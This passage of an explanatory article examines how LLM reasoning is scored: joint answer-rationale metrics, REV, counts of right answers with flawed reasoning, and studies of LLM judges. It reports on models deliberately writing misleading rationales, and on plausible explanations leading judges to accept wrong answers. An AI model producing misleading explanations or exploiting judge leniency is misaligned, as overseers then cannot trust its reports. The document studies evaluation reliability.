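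The way the answers were marked may explain much of this. A program marked the blanks by exact match. The base version of the same Qwen model got 37.14% of them right and had a joint score of 35.95%, while the chat version had far lower accuracy but nearly the same joint score. The chat version may often have given an acceptable answer in a form that the program rejected. If so, the credit for wrong answers partly made up for a marking error.

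Dong and colleagues also give six examples of possible guessing by GPT-4o. One is a real case of wrong reasoning. GPT-4o had to find how many nodes are on level 4 of a complete binary tree with 20 nodes. Such a tree fills each level before starting the next, so levels 0 to 3 hold 15 nodes and level 4 holds the remaining five. GPT-4o answered five, but in its explanation it put four nodes on levels 0 to 3.

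In two of the other examples, the gold rationale seems to be at fault. The first question is how many attributes a database table needs for an entity with five attributes, three of which form its key, and a one-to-many relationship with itself. GPT-4o correctly answered eight, because each row needs a second copy of the three-part key to point to a related row, and chose "none of the above" over 4, 5 and 6. In the gold rationale, the table keeps only the five attributes, which contradicts the answer key. The second question is about the starting interval of a sorting algorithm. GPT-4o correctly derived 40 from the sequence 1, 4, 13, 40, 121, while the gold rationale starts from half the array size, 50, followed by an attempt to justify 40.

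### Two models with the same joint score

For example, suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. A gives full rationales for 40 of its right answers and wrong rationales for the other 20, and all its rationales for wrong answers are wrong. B gives 20 full, 20 partial and 20 wrong rationales for its right answers, and full rationales for 20 of its wrong answers.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
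|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Rationale credit on right answers only | 67% | 50% |
| Rationale credit on all answers | 40% | 50% |
| Accuracy × rationale credit on right answers | 40% | 30% |
| CLR-Bench joint score | 40% | 40% |

A does better on two of the measures, B does better on one, and they tie at 40 points under CLR-Bench's rule. All of A's points come from full rationales on right answers. B gets 20 points from full rationales on right answers, 10 from partial ones, and 10 from the rationales behind wrong answers.

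Both models have 20 right answers with wrong rationales, but none of the five measures gives that number. A third model would get the same joint score of 40% with no such answers if it had 20 full and 40 partial rationales on its right answers and wrong rationales on all its wrong answers. All three models have an accuracy of 60% and a joint score of 40%, so the difference between the two scores can't be used to count guesses.

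The joint score can still distinguish between models with the same accuracy. Qwen2.5 32B Instruct and GPT-4 Turbo both had 63.31% accuracy on CLR-Bench, but Qwen had a higher joint score, 42.29%, because its rationales earned more credit overall. The score doesn't show whether those rationales contained fewer errors, were more complete, or earned more credit on wrong answers.

### A wrong answer with a sound rationale

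Partial credit makes the most sense for problems with several steps, where a good method can fail on one piece of arithmetic. In the coin problem, the response with the arithmetic slip uses a method that works for other numbers of tosses, unlike the response that gets the right answer by fluke. The slip is therefore arguably the better sign that a model will do well on similar problems.

Physics teachers have found a way to grade the method without the arithmetic. In *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (2024), students explained their approach to exam problems, and graders used the explanations to give partial credit. For one problem, the explanation could not contain any numbers. Students had to say how many stages they had split the process into, and which conservation law applied to each stage and why. Under that rule, the slip would become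 "count the sequences with exactly two heads and divide by the number of all sequences", which is correct. The fluke would become "divide the number of tosses by the number of sequences", which is obviously wrong.

One objection to giving credit for a good rationale when the answer is wrong is practical. A dose calculation with a misplaced decimal point is no use to a patient, however good the method. A rationale can also match the gold one while contradicting the model's own answer. Plüster and colleagues print an example from an older model, NLX-GPT. Asked "is it summer?", the model answered yes, "because there is snow on the ground". The human reference answered no and gave the same snow as evidence. CLR-Bench's rationale prompt shows the judge only the two rationales, so the judge could find a close match and award credit to an explanation that contradicts the model's answer.

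Kayser and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that an explanation of a wrong answer is always false, which they call a simplified scenario. This assumption is reasonable for one-line explanations of images but too harsh for a long derivation with one slip near the end. For derivations, half credit seems fair if the judge also checks that the rationale leads to the model's own answer.

The wording of the rubric can rule out partial credit before any combining rule applies. A judge that applies OMIBench's alignment scale literally gives the slip a 1, because the higher levels are worded for responses with the right result. That 1 converts to a rationale grade of 0, so the slip earns nothing under CLR-Bench's table or any of the other rules. The fluke could get a 2, which converts to a grade of 0.25.

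*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) has a similar problem with its 0-to-1 scale, where each level describes both the answer and the reasoning. A score of 0.75 is for a mostly correct answer with generally correct reasoning, and 0.25 is for a fundamentally incorrect answer with serious fallacies. The slip has an answer that fits 0.25 and reasoning close to 0.75, so the judge has to ignore half of whichever description it chooses.

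CLR-Bench's rationale prompt doesn't mention the final answer, but the benchmark can still wrongly score the fluke above the slip. The prompt gives 0.5 to a rationale that is partially correct but is incomplete or contains incorrect information, and a judge could reasonably give that score to both. The table then gives the slip 0.25 and the fluke 0.5.

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Rationale-Answer Alignment of LVLMs via Self-Rationale Calibration*, use a judge to score the answer and rationale together instead of combining them with a fixed table. They wanted to train a model on its own better responses and found that right answers often came with false or insufficient rationales. The judge is given the question, the correct answer and two responses, each with a rationale and an answer, and scores how much better one response is than the other from −5 to 5. Because the order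 of the responses affected the scores, they run each comparison in both orders and add up the results to rank the responses. This works for choosing training examples, but it only compares responses to the same question. The relative weight of answer and rationale also depends on the judge, so a reader can't inspect it as they could in a table.

### Rationales that only restate the answer

Another NLX-GPT output answers "what is this?" with "shower because it is a shower stall". The answer is right and the rationale contains nothing false, but it gives no reason. If a judge gives the rationale a decent grade, a joint score in effect counts the right answer twice.

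Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, propose a measure of what a rationale adds beyond restating the answer. They first combine the question and the answer into a plain statement. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the statement is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then train two language models to predict the answer, one from this statement alone and one from the statement together with a rationale. If b is the statement, r the text of the rationale and y the answer, the score is:

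REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

Here g′ is the probability that a model assigns to the answer when given only the statement, and g is the probability from the model that is also given the rationale. If the rationale raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, REV is about 0.59, using natural logarithms. If the probability stays at 0.5, REV is 0. If it falls to 0.3, REV is about −0.51, which means the rationale counts against the answer it should support.

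On a set of commonsense questions, REV ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as human raters, with human-written rationales at the top. It gave bare restatements low scores, as intended. Two older measures, which test only whether a rationale helps a model predict the answer, scored them quite high. REV also agreed with people about 80% of the time on whether each of 250 rationales from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, supported its answer.

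REV measures how much a rationale supports the model's answer, right or wrong, and doesn't measure whether the rationale is factually correct. "There can be zero, one, two or three heads, so the chance is one in four" gives a reason for 1/4, so it could well get a positive score. When Chen, Brahman and colleagues scored chain-of-thought rationales from GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, average REV was close for right and wrong answers. GPT-3 got 77% of the answers right and LaMDA only 59%, yet LaMDA's average REV was slightly higher, at 0.99 to 0.92. The researchers therefore recommend reporting REV alongside accuracy, and leave a combined measure to future work.

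## How often right answers come with wrong reasoning

A joint score can't show how many right answers rest on wrong reasoning. To find out, researchers have to collect right answers and read the reasoning behind each one. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this for 50 grade-school word problems that Google's LaMDA had answered correctly. The reasoning was sound in 48 of the solutions, and in the other two LaMDA had reached the answer by coincidence.

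In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked many more solutions, most of them to harder problems. They sampled right answers from twelve open models in the Qwen and Llama families. They then hired annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find the first wrong step, if any, with the help of a reference solution. Annotators could call a step wrong for a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification the argument needed.

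| Problem set | Level | Right answers checked | With a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | High-school competition | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The GSM8K figure is consistent with the two in 50 that Wei and colleagues found on word problems from the same set. The share of right answers with wrong reasoning rose with difficulty for all the models, and Zheng and colleagues found no model notably worse than the rest.

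Solution length explains little of this rise, although longer solutions give a model more chances to make an error. The GSM8K solutions averaged about five steps, so if errors are independent, 3.5% implies errors in roughly 0.7% of steps. The Omni-MATH solutions averaged about eight steps, and at that rate only 5.5% of eight-step solutions would contain an error. The error rate per step must have been far higher on Omni-MATH, which isn't surprising for Olympiad problems.

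The true share on the harder sets may be even higher. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, named the same first error or agreed that there was none, and they discarded about 30% of solutions for lack of agreement. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on 80% of the error-free ones but only 48% of the flawed ones, so flawed solutions were probably more likely to be discarded.

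*CHAMP* found even higher rates with the best models of its day. For this set of 270 high-school competition problems, Mao, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *CHAMP*, gave each of four models about a quarter of the problems and marked the first objective mistake in every solution themselves. An unpromising strategy did not count as a mistake. Since a fully correct solution also has the right answer, the last column follows from the two before it:

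| Model | Right answer | Fully correct solution | Right answers with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56.7% | 22.4% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | 54.4% | 17.6% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.3% | 6.0% | 83% |
| PaLM 2 Medium | 19.1% | 1.5% | 92% |

Together, the models gave 111 right answers but only 32 fully correct solutions. Mao and colleagues then repeated the test with a list of relevant theorems and hints in the prompt. The number of right answers rose only to 114, but the number of fully correct solutions doubled to 64, an improvement that scoring only the final answers would have missed.

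*CHAMP*'s rates are high partly because many of its problems were originally proofs. Mao and colleagues rewrote them so that a program could check the answer. "Prove that n⁴ + 4ⁿ is never prime for n > 1" became a question about how many n from 1 to 99 make n⁴ + 4ⁿ prime, and the answer is 1. A model can test a few values, guess that the pattern continues, and get full marks without proving anything. Always giving the most common answer of each type, such as "no" for a yes/no question, would have scored 33%.

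### The share of right answers that are lucky

A little algebra shows how many lucky answers to expect from guessing alone. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and reasons soundly on all of them. On the rest it guesses, and each guess has a chance g of being right. Its right answers make up k + (1 − k)g of all the questions, and (1 − k)g of that comes from guesses, so the lucky share of right answers is:

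(1 − k)g / (k + (1 − k)g)

A model that can solve 60 of 100 yes/no questions and guesses on the other 40 will get about 20 of those 40 right. About 25% of its 80 right answers are then lucky guesses. With four options per question, only about 10 of the guesses are right, so the lucky share falls to about 10 out of 70, or 14%.

| Share of questions known | Yes/no | Four options | One chance in 100 |
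|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 50% | 4% |
| 60% | 25% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 5% | 3% | 0.1% |

The lucky share is largest when the questions are hard for the model and the answers are easy to guess. An evaluator can't observe k directly but can estimate it from the accuracy A, because k = (A − g)/(1 − g). The lucky share is then g(1 − A) / (A(1 − g)).

This helps explain a result from *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2024). Llama 2 7B, a small open model, correctly answered 59% of questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that each require several facts. GPT-4, given the relevant facts, judged only 19% of the rationales behind those correct answers to be valid. Its judging seems to have been reasonable, with a kappa of 0.62 against the researchers' own ratings of 100 rationales.

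But 59% is barely better than guessing. By the formula, Llama knew about 18% of the answers, and about 69% of its right answers were lucky guesses. Even if it had given a perfect rationale for every answer it knew, only about 31% of its right answers would have had a valid rationale. So the 19% mostly reflects a weak model on a yes/no test, and we shouldn't expect a similar figure from a model that gets 95% of the same questions right.

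Guessing explains a smaller share of these cases on *CHAMP*. If GPT-4 Turbo had guessed the most common answer whenever it was stuck, with a 33% chance of being right, about 38% of its right answers would have been lucky guesses. Mao and colleagues found mistakes in the reasoning behind 61% of its right answers. The formula treats knowledge as all or nothing, so it leaves out solutions with a sound idea and a harmless mistake, as well as wrong methods that happen to work, as in the coin problem. Also, a model that can rule out two of four options has a 50% chance of guessing right, so g is often higher than one divided by the number of options.

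Multiple-choice questions also make it easier to recover from an error. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps how each step in a model's reasoning depends on earlier ones, to see whether an erroneous step feeds into the final answer. For OpenAI's open model GPT-oss and two models without special reasoning training, erroneous steps went unused much more often on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, than on AIME, a mathematics competition with no answer options. On a chemistry question, for instance, a model can write out a molecule's structure incorrectly and still pick the right option.

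A model is more likely to reach a right answer by luck if it gets several attempts. Some evaluators count a problem as solved if any of N attempts gives the right answer, a measure known as pass@N. A model that picks at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions to mathematics problems step by step, and found that pass@N was more vulnerable than other measures to right answers with flawed reasoning.

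Still, an answer that looks like a guess may rest on some understanding. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compare two versions of a machine-learning study, one of which has a planted flaw, and choose the sound one. Some models chose correctly when the versions came in one order and wrongly when the order was reversed, which suggests they were picking by position. A judge, Claude Opus 4.7, read the reasoning behind the correct choices. In almost all of them, the model had identified the relevant part of the flawed design, and in most it had also correctly explained what was wrong. These models seem to have known something about the flaw, but not enough to resist the effect of the order.

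### The rheumatoid arthritis study

*Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how scientists use reasoning models, cites a model that diagnosed patients with 95% accuracy although 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect. These figures seem to suggest that most right diagnoses come with wrong reasoning. They come from *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (Maharana, Verma and colleagues, 2025), which tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on patient records from a hospital in India. The models had to decide whether each patient had rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints.

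The two percentages have different denominators. Maharana and colleagues measured accuracy on 60 patients but had specialists grade the reasoning for only ten, five with the disease and five without.

Accuracy of 95% is also less impressive given that 85% of the patients in the full dataset had rheumatoid arthritis. If the 60 test patients had a similar mix, a program that always answered "rheumatoid arthritis" would have been right about 85% of the time, which is more often than several of the setups were.

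Maharana and colleagues never show how they calculated the 68%. It refers to "reasoning" in the paper's abstract, "reasoning tokens" (small pieces of text) in the introduction and explanations in the conclusion. They do give detailed ratings for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each in four setups. The specialists rated one to four of the ten explanations in each setup as correct, or 24 of 80 in total. The other 70% had a minor or major flaw, so the 68% probably includes minor flaws too. For Gemini, the ratings imply major flaws in 19 of 40 explanations, but six of the 40 were for wrong diagnoses, so even this isn't a count of right answers with wrong reasoning.

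Another problem is that the specialists were probably grading explanations written after the diagnosis. In the prompts that Maharana and colleagues print, the model first gives only a diagnosis. A separate prompt then supplies that diagnosis and asks for points for and against it. In one example with a "major flaw", Gemini supports its diagnosis with the patient's "prior diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis", but the only such diagnosis in the printed record is the doctor's final one, which the model was supposed to find. The same record lists joint swelling as the patient's main complaint but later lists swelling as absent, and Gemini gives the swelling as a point in favor and its absence as a point against.

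Later that year, *Right Diagnoses For the Wrong Reasons* (Verma, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger test by much the same team, with six models and 50 new cases. Three clinicians rated the explanations and accepted 36 of the 50 from Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only six from QwQ, an open reasoning model. The best diagnostic accuracy was 82%, but 84% of the patients had rheumatoid arthritis, so always giving that diagnosis might have done slightly better. The ratings again cover all cases, whether or not the diagnosis was right.

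Clinicians accepted 25% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's explanations in the first study and 72% in the second, which suggests how much such figures depend on the cases, the setup and the raters. Both studies give reasons to distrust the models' explanations, but neither supports a general claim about the share of right diagnoses with wrong reasoning.

### Strict and lenient graders

The measured rate of flawed reasoning can depend more on the grader than on the model. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and reported flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of their right answers, depending on the model. On GSM8K, one of the test sets, the average was 55%. In *ProcessBench*, human experts found errors in the reasoning behind 3.5% of right answers to the same kind of problem, also from open models.

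Advani had three LLM judges give each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong, and called a solution flawed if its average was below 0.8. This cutoff is not especially strict, since a five-step solution with one completely wrong step averages exactly 0.8 and passes, whereas *ProcessBench* would count it as flawed. The rate is most likely higher because the judges marked down many steps that a mathematician would have accepted. The judges agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.66, but three models can make the same mistakes, and Advani doesn't report a comparison with human ratings.

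Advani introduces the problem with a clear example. A model asked for 15% of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The right multiplier is 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the answer is right only because two errors cancel out. It's hard to believe that more than half of the right answers to grade-school problems look like this.

At the other extreme, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, used a test that flawed reasoning can easily pass. They gave six models multiple-choice questions on history, politics and general facts in English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Ukrainian and Korean. They then translated the reasoning into English, removed the final answer, and used Llama 4 Scout to identify which option the remaining text supported, if any. The reasoning failed if that option differed from the original model's answer.

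Ovalle and colleagues give one failure rate for all answers and another for wrong answers. If A is the accuracy, T the overall rate and W the rate among wrong answers, the rate among right answers is (T − (1 − A)W)/A. This is about 0.6% for Qwen3-32B in English with thinking mode on, and about 9% for several models in Korean. The lucky reasoning in the coin problem would not count as a failure, because "three tosses, eight outcomes" leads to 3/8. The rates may also partly reflect how they were measured. Llama 4 Scout chose the same option as human annotators in only 62.5% of 24 cases, and some of the extra failures in Korean could come from translation.

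These counts at least use the same unit, a whole solution with a right answer. In OMIBench, reviewers found logical errors in 46% of key steps, but that figure isn't directly comparable because it counts steps and isn't limited to solutions with right answers. If two of a solution's five key steps are wrong, its error rate is 40% by steps, but it counts as one flawed solution.

Some graders also forgive errors that others count. Wang, Yang and colleagues let their annotators ignore minor errors that didn't affect the final answer. A missing justification can count as an error in *ProcessBench*, but not in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, which accepts an incomplete argument if it contains no false claim. A model that writes terse solutions would do much better under the rule that accepts incomplete arguments.

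### Newer models and more serious errors

Most of the models in these counts are now several generations old. *CHAMP* and *ProcessBench* are good evidence about models from 2023 and 2024, and about the effect of difficulty, but their percentages don't apply to current models.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) provide a more recent comparison in *The Open Proof Corpus*. They recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it to mark proofs by six models as correct or incorrect. For 112 competition problems with a final answer, they kept only solutions with the right answer, so every failed proof was a right answer without a correct argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy when the proof also had to be correct, while OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. Models of about the same age can differ this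 widely, which is a reason to measure the rate for each model instead of assuming a general one.

The 8% may partly reflect grading errors. When two judges marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, which gives p of about 5%. Errors at that rate could account for much of Gemini's loss but not o3's.

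An error is more serious when more of the argument depends on it. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) have a panel of LLM judges label each defect as neutral, minor, major or fatal. One solution to an Olympiad problem required every root of the equation rᵏ + rᵏ⁻¹ + … + r − k = 0, apart from r = 1, to have an absolute value below 1. For k = 2 the left side factors into (r − 1)(r + 2), so −2 is also a root. A judge called the error fatal because the rest of the argument depended on it. The panel found at least one defect worse than neutral in 877 (46%) of 1,920 solutions that the open model Nemotron 3 Super wrote for 2026 AIME problems. That total includes solutions with wrong answers, and Wang, Singh and colleagues didn't check the severity labels against human judgments.

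*The Answer Is Not the Argument* has the most informative count for recent models because it classifies errors by what depended on them. Three frontier models at the time, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each solved 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers left out multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder. Physicists annotated about three quarters of the solutions and LLMs annotated all of them. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

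Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained an error, or about 16%. Most of those errors did no damage:

| Type of error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In a line of thought that the model corrected or abandoned | 8 |
| In a side claim that the answer didn't need | 7 |
| In a calculation, but too small or too isolated to change the answer | 7 |
| In the argument for the answer itself | 2 |

The number of right answers with a seriously wrong argument is therefore 24 (16%) if harmless errors count and 2 (1.3%) if they don't. The lower figure rests on only two cases, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4% or 5%. The higher figure is also uncertain, because the human and LLM annotations agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79% of the time, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24.

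In one of the two serious cases, the question was how a mute on a violin's bridge changes the parameters used to model the instrument, including whether the last parameter in a list goes up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases. The last parameter was a resonance frequency, which goes down because the mute adds mass. Although the question was not multiple-choice, a guess had an even chance of getting that part right.

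In the other, the question was how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that two of them must be exactly equal, and used a wrong frequency to calculate them. The true values are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the model's count was still right.

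## Whether judges notice wrong reasoning behind a right answer

In the violin and spectrum problems, people found the errors by checking each argument, since the final answers didn't reveal them. A rationale score helps in such cases only if the judge also finds the errors, and a correct answer can make them harder to notice.

One reason judges can miss wrong reasoning behind a right answer is that a right answer is evidence of good reasoning. Most of the right answers in *ProcessBench* had no wrong step behind them, whereas a wrong answer always has an error somewhere. A judge that can't tell whether a step is valid can therefore guess more accurately by looking at the answer. But the evaluator has already scored the answer, so a rationale grade based partly on it counts the answer twice.

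A correct answer can also lead a judge to read the explanation too generously. In the coin problem, the fluke explanation is only "Three tosses, eight outcomes, so 3/8." A judge could easily take "three" to mean the three sequences with exactly two heads, and so give credit for an argument the model never made.

A judge may find an error but deduct very little for it. This problem calls for clearer rules about how much to deduct, whereas a stronger judge or a gold rationale might help when the judge misses the error. The judge's written comments help show which problem occurred. In the gambler example from Nagarkar and colleagues, the judge never mentioned that the method was wrong for the problem, so it probably missed the error.

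### Errors that a judge names but barely deducts for

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with expert markers on 224 solutions that high-school students wrote in real mathematics exams. Each of the 14 problems had its own point scale, and the judge had a reference solution with points for each step. The table also covers 224 solutions to the same problems by small open models, which the researchers told to answer as students would.

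| Judge | Same score as the expert, student solutions | Same score, model solutions | Off by 2 points or more, student solutions | Off by 2 or more, model solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

When a second person marked 50 of the student solutions with the same rubric, the two human scores matched exactly 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more. The rubric was therefore clear enough for people to apply consistently.

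An exact match is harder on a long scale than on a 1-to-5 scale. The four student solutions that Mao, Xu and colleagues discuss in detail are all marked out of 14, so a two-point difference equals only about 0.6 of a point on a 1-to-5 scale. Some of the disagreements over their scores would disappear on the shorter scale.

For rationale scoring, the results on model solutions are more relevant, and they are considerably better than those on student solutions. Mao, Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to students' more varied and less predictable mistakes. Handwriting recognition and translation into English may also have made the student solutions harder to mark, although the researchers removed those with serious transcription problems. However, errors by small models may be easier to spot than errors by the strongest models.

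In one of the detailed cases, a student had to simplify a trigonometric function and prove an inequality about it. The student replaced 2 sin x cos x, which equals sin 2x, with 2 sin 2x. The expert gave the solution 2 out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro gave it 11, although its comment described the substitution as a major error. The comment also noted that the wrong function happens to have the same minimum as the right one on the relevant interval, −1/2, a coincidence much like the one in the coin problem.

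The high score came from follow-through credit, marks for later steps that would be right if the earlier result were. Many exam boards give such credit, so Gemini's policy isn't absurd, but the expert did not allow it here. Human markers may share conventions about when to give it that a judge has to guess.

Another student had to find the value of t that makes a sequence geometric, so that each term is the same multiple of the one before. The student compared the first three terms and correctly got t = 1, but never showed that the pattern continues. Gemini flagged the missing proof and took off one point out of seven, then took off three more for a missing term in a later sum. It gave a total of 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

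Gemini's other two scores look more like generous reading. In a triangle problem, the student had found that angle B is 60°, the side opposite it is 3, and the other two sides add up to 6. The student then wrote that all three sides are 3 "by the Law of Cosines". The conclusion is correct, because the law gives 9 as the product of the two unknown sides, but the student didn't show that step. Gemini treated the algebra as done and gave 14 out of 14. The expert gave 9, because this step and several others that the rubric required were missing. In the last case, a fragment of a derivation ended with "Solving gives: a = 1", which is the right value under another letter. Gemini called it a valid alternative method and gave it 7 out of 14, while the expert gave it 1.

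Mao, Xu and colleagues chose these four cases to illustrate large over-scores, so they don't show how common each kind is. The researchers also classified all 64 student solutions on which Gemini's score was off by at least two points. They attributed 26 of these errors to how severely to penalize a mistake, 20 to gaps in the logic, and 18 to skipped steps or unusual presentation. None fell into their fourth category, valid methods that the rubric didn't anticipate. When a strong judge awards points for each step, valid alternative methods may be less of a problem than the wording of OMIBench's alignment scale suggests.

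The 224 solutions include both right and wrong answers, so the overall figures don't isolate the effect of a correct answer. An evaluator would have to give a judge the same flawed reasoning twice to isolate it, once with the right answer at the end and once with a wrong one.

### Right answers with deliberately wrong rationales

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, came closer to testing the right-answer case on its own. They told a model to answer a question correctly but explain the answer wrongly, without hinting that anything was wrong. In their example, the response to 2 + 2 is 4, "because adding two and two gives five". They then asked the same model whether the response had the correct answer but incorrect or misleading reasoning, and counted a "yes" as a success.

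The score is (p − 0.5)/0.5, where p is the share of successes, because a coin flip would succeed half the time. A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and 1 means it answered yes every time.

| Model | Said "yes" | Score after correcting for chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 82% | 0.65 |
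| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 0.56 |
| Mistral Large | 73% | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 47% | −0.05 |
| All models | 79% | 0.58 |

These scores, highest for GPT-4o and no better than chance for GPT-5, should not be read as a ranking of judges, because the same model wrote the rationale and judged it, and either step can fail. If GPT-5 tried to write a wrong explanation but wrote a sound one, or if its answer was wrong, then "no" was the correct judgment but counted as a failure. A model that tends not to produce misleading explanations could therefore score badly here and still be a good judge. Mancoridis and Hitzig excluded outright refusals, but not responses that only partly complied.

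A high score is ambiguous too, because a model that always answers yes would get 1.00. GPT-4o also answered yes 92% of the time in a companion test, where it had to confirm that its correct reasoning was correct. To rule out a habit of agreeing, the researchers would have needed to ask the "right answer, wrong reasoning" question about sound rationales too. They acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate agreement from consistency.

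In another test, though, the models had to give a right answer with incomplete reasoning and then say whether the reasoning was incomplete. They said yes only 46% of the time on average, so they can't simply have been agreeing with everything. Missing steps may be harder to detect than false ones, which would fit how Gemini handled the triangle problem. The models may also have written more complete reasoning than they were asked to.

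There were only about 33 attempts per model on each test, so GPT-5's 47% has a standard error of 8 percentage points. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers also kept only those that the model had answered correctly. In practice, models more often reach right answers through wrong reasoning on questions that are hard for them, where a judge of similar ability would have less knowledge to check the reasoning against. A better test would give every judge the same set of flawed rationales, checked by people and mixed with sound ones.

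### More lenient or less able to tell the difference

The influence between answer and rationale also runs the other way, because a fluent rationale can make a wrong answer look right. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 judges that can read images. Each judge saw an image, a question and an answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct without a reference. The researchers kept the answer fixed and varied the explanation. On average, the judges rejected the answers at these rates:

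| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain explanation written afterwards | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| The model's chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |

Explanations made the judges accept more wrong answers, but also more right ones. A judge could become more lenient without getting worse at telling right from wrong, as a teacher who lowers the pass mark can still rank the students correctly.

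Cai and colleagues separated the two effects with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let W be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and R the share of right answers it rejects. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and smaller shares give negative numbers. Then:

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½[z(W) + z(R)]

The first measure, d′, is how well the judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and higher is better. The second, c, is the judge's strictness, and a lower value means a more lenient judge. Using the average rates in the table, a plain explanation moves c from about −0.46 to −0.84, while d′ goes from 0.54 to 0.61. The researchers also calculated both measures for each judge separately and found much the same pattern, with a clear shift toward leniency and no clear change in average discrimination.

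Leniency alone can still distort an evaluation. Suppose half of a model's answers are right. At the average rates above, the judges would accept 67% of its answers without explanations and 79% of the same answers with plain explanations. An evaluator who compared a model that explains its answers with one that doesn't could mistake this gap for a difference in ability.

Most of the effect doesn't show up in the judges' overall accuracy, which fell by less than two percentage points because the extra right answers they accepted nearly made up for the extra wrong ones. Explanations also changed verdicts that the judges had been confident in. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had called definitely incorrect once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added text was generic and gave no support for the answer.

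Adding explanations to wrong answers lowered the open models' rejection rate by about 20 percentage points but slightly raised it for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect on average as plain explanations, so an explanation can make a judge less likely to reject a wrong answer even when the model that wrote it wasn't trying to persuade.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) reports a similar comparison with text. The small model Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. Judges marked its answers first without its reasoning and then with it. The paper gives both kinds of error as shares of all 500 answers, so the table converts them to shares of the wrong and right answers, and adds d′.

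| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without → with | d′, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

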